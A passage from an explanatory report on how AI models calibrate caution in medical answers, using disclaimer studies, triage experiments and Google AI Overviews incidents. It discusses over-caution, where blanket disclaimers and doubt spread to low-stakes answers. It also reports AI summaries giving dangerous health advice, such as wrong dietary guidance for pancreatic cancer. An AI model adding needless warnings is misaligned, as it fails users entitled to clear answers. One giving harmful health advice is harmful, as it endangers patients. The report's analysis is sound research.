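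The difference is statistically significant and is consistent with carry-over in tone. But the study did not test whether the models interpreted the high-risk images more carefully. Suspicious images may also be harder to read, so the disclaimers could reflect that difficulty rather than the higher risk.

It is also unclear whether the overall decline is bad. Models that were better at reading the images used fewer disclaimers, and an accurate answer without a warning may serve a patient better than a wrong answer with one. Sharma and colleagues think disclaimers should be mandatory in medical answers and should adapt to the seriousness of the case. The argument for adapting them is stronger than the argument for requiring them, since a warning on every answer doesn't help readers identify the risky ones.

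### When the stakes depend on the user

Suppose 2% of the people who ask "Can I eat this soft cheese?" are pregnant. For them, a wrong answer does 500 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For everyone else, the harm and the good are equal. If a model has no information about who is asking, the average harm is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 500, or about 11 times the good, so the threshold formula allows an 8% chance of error. If the model could identify the pregnant users, the formula would allow only a 0.2% chance for them and 50% for everyone else, so the 8% threshold is far too lax for pregnant users and stricter than necessary for the rest.

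A tester can measure whether a model makes this distinction by keeping the question fixed and changing one fact about the user earlier in the conversation. The triage study did something similar, but it mostly changed facts that should make no difference. In some variants, family or friends said the symptoms were nothing to worry about. In the borderline cases, this raised the share of answers with a changed urgency recommendation from 3% to 13%, though nearly all the changed recommendations remained medically acceptable.

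Race, sex and obstacles such as a lack of insurance had no statistically significant effect. But the samples were small, and the results are compatible with ChatGPT Health underestimating Black patients' needs anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than white patients'.

Those results test whether a model resists irrelevant information about a user, not whether it becomes more careful when it learns that the user is pregnant or takes blood thinners. Xiao and colleagues switched off memory and personalisation where they could and gave the chatbots no information about the user beyond the question. That made the comparison fair, but it meant the chatbots couldn't draw on earlier conversations, where such facts usually appear.

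A model can ask for missing facts, but asking could not help in either study. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to choose an answer anyway, and Xiao and colleagues graded a chatbot's first reply even if it requested more information. In HealthBench, asking for context was one of the models' weak spots.

Facts a model remembers about a user could also make it less careful. Sharma and colleagues propose studying whether models omit safety messages for users who seem to have medical training. A nurse may need fewer explanations, but a wrong dose is just as dangerous to the patient.

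### Google's standard and its AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews can be compared with a published standard. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that some of these summaries gave dangerous health advice. *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), the OECD's entry on the case in a database of AI incidents, mentions advice to patients with cancer and liver disease.

Briefly's *Google AI Overviews put people at risk of harm* reports that one summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which contradicts nutritional guidance and could raise their risk of dying. Other summaries misinterpreted liver tests in ways that could lead seriously ill people to think they were healthy, or gave wrong information about women's cancer tests. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources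 and recommended expert advice.

Under Google's manual, a web page that gave the same advice about pancreatic cancer would probably get the Lowest rating, because it would be harmfully inaccurate on a "Your Money or Your Life" topic. Google's reply is mostly about sourcing and tone. A link to a reputable source and a suggestion to consult an expert are useful, but neither corrects the advice about food. Google's point about the screenshots is stronger, because text missing from them might have qualified the advice.

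Google later removed the summaries for some searches about liver tests. They had given normal ranges without accounting for factors such as age, sex and ethnicity, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). The removal covered only particular phrases. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded searches could still produce a summary. Google did not comment on individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context. Because this kind of refusal depends on wording, it protects only patients who happen to use a blocked phrase.

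Google says its summaries tell people when to seek expert advice or check the information. But the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google did not deny that disclaimers are absent when users first see medical advice. When disclaimers appear, they are below the summary in smaller, lighter type. A test that searched the full text would count a disclaimer that many readers never see.

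These cases show that bad answers can occur despite a strict written standard, but not how often. Journalists looked for failures, and nobody counted the errors in a random sample of health summaries or compared their accuracy with that of summaries about films. Google's health summaries may be more accurate than its others and still contain some dangerous mistakes. Google may also hold AI answers to a separate standard.

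### Tracing an answer back to a guideline

Even a perfect matched-question test would show only that a model behaves differently when the stakes rise. The cause might be a rating guideline, but it could also be a hidden instruction that the company adds to every conversation, a search tool that finds better sources for medical questions, or a separate filter. The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health, for example, may not come from the language model. Xiao and colleagues could verify only the model name on the screen, not the hidden instructions, the safety settings or the exact version that answered.

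Sharma and colleagues faced the same problem in explaining why disclaimers declined. Raters may have preferred answers without them, a company may have changed its guideline, or product managers may have found them annoying. Any of these would have caused the same decline. If raters were responsible, the comparison data would show them choosing answers without disclaimers over similar answers with them. Few companies publish which ratings trained which model, so outsiders can't check.

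Small experiments provide firmer evidence because the researchers control the training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, the penalty for errors changed how often models abstained. But a program could check the answers exactly, so the penalty went directly into the reward without depending on human raters, who make mistakes.

A company could test the whole chain by running the two-model comparison suggested for over-caution with real raters. The raters would judge the same answers under an ordinary guideline for one model and a tiered guideline for the other. Suppose the first model expresses doubt in 10% of its low-stakes answers and 20% of its high-stakes answers, and the second does so in 30% and 65%. If the company tested only high-stakes questions, it would attribute a rise of 45 percentage points to the tier. But doubt also rose by 20 points on low-stakes questions, so 20 of the 45 points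 are caution that spread to everything and the other 25 are carry-over in tone. The company would then have to compare wrong answers in the same way to find out whether the second model was any more accurate.
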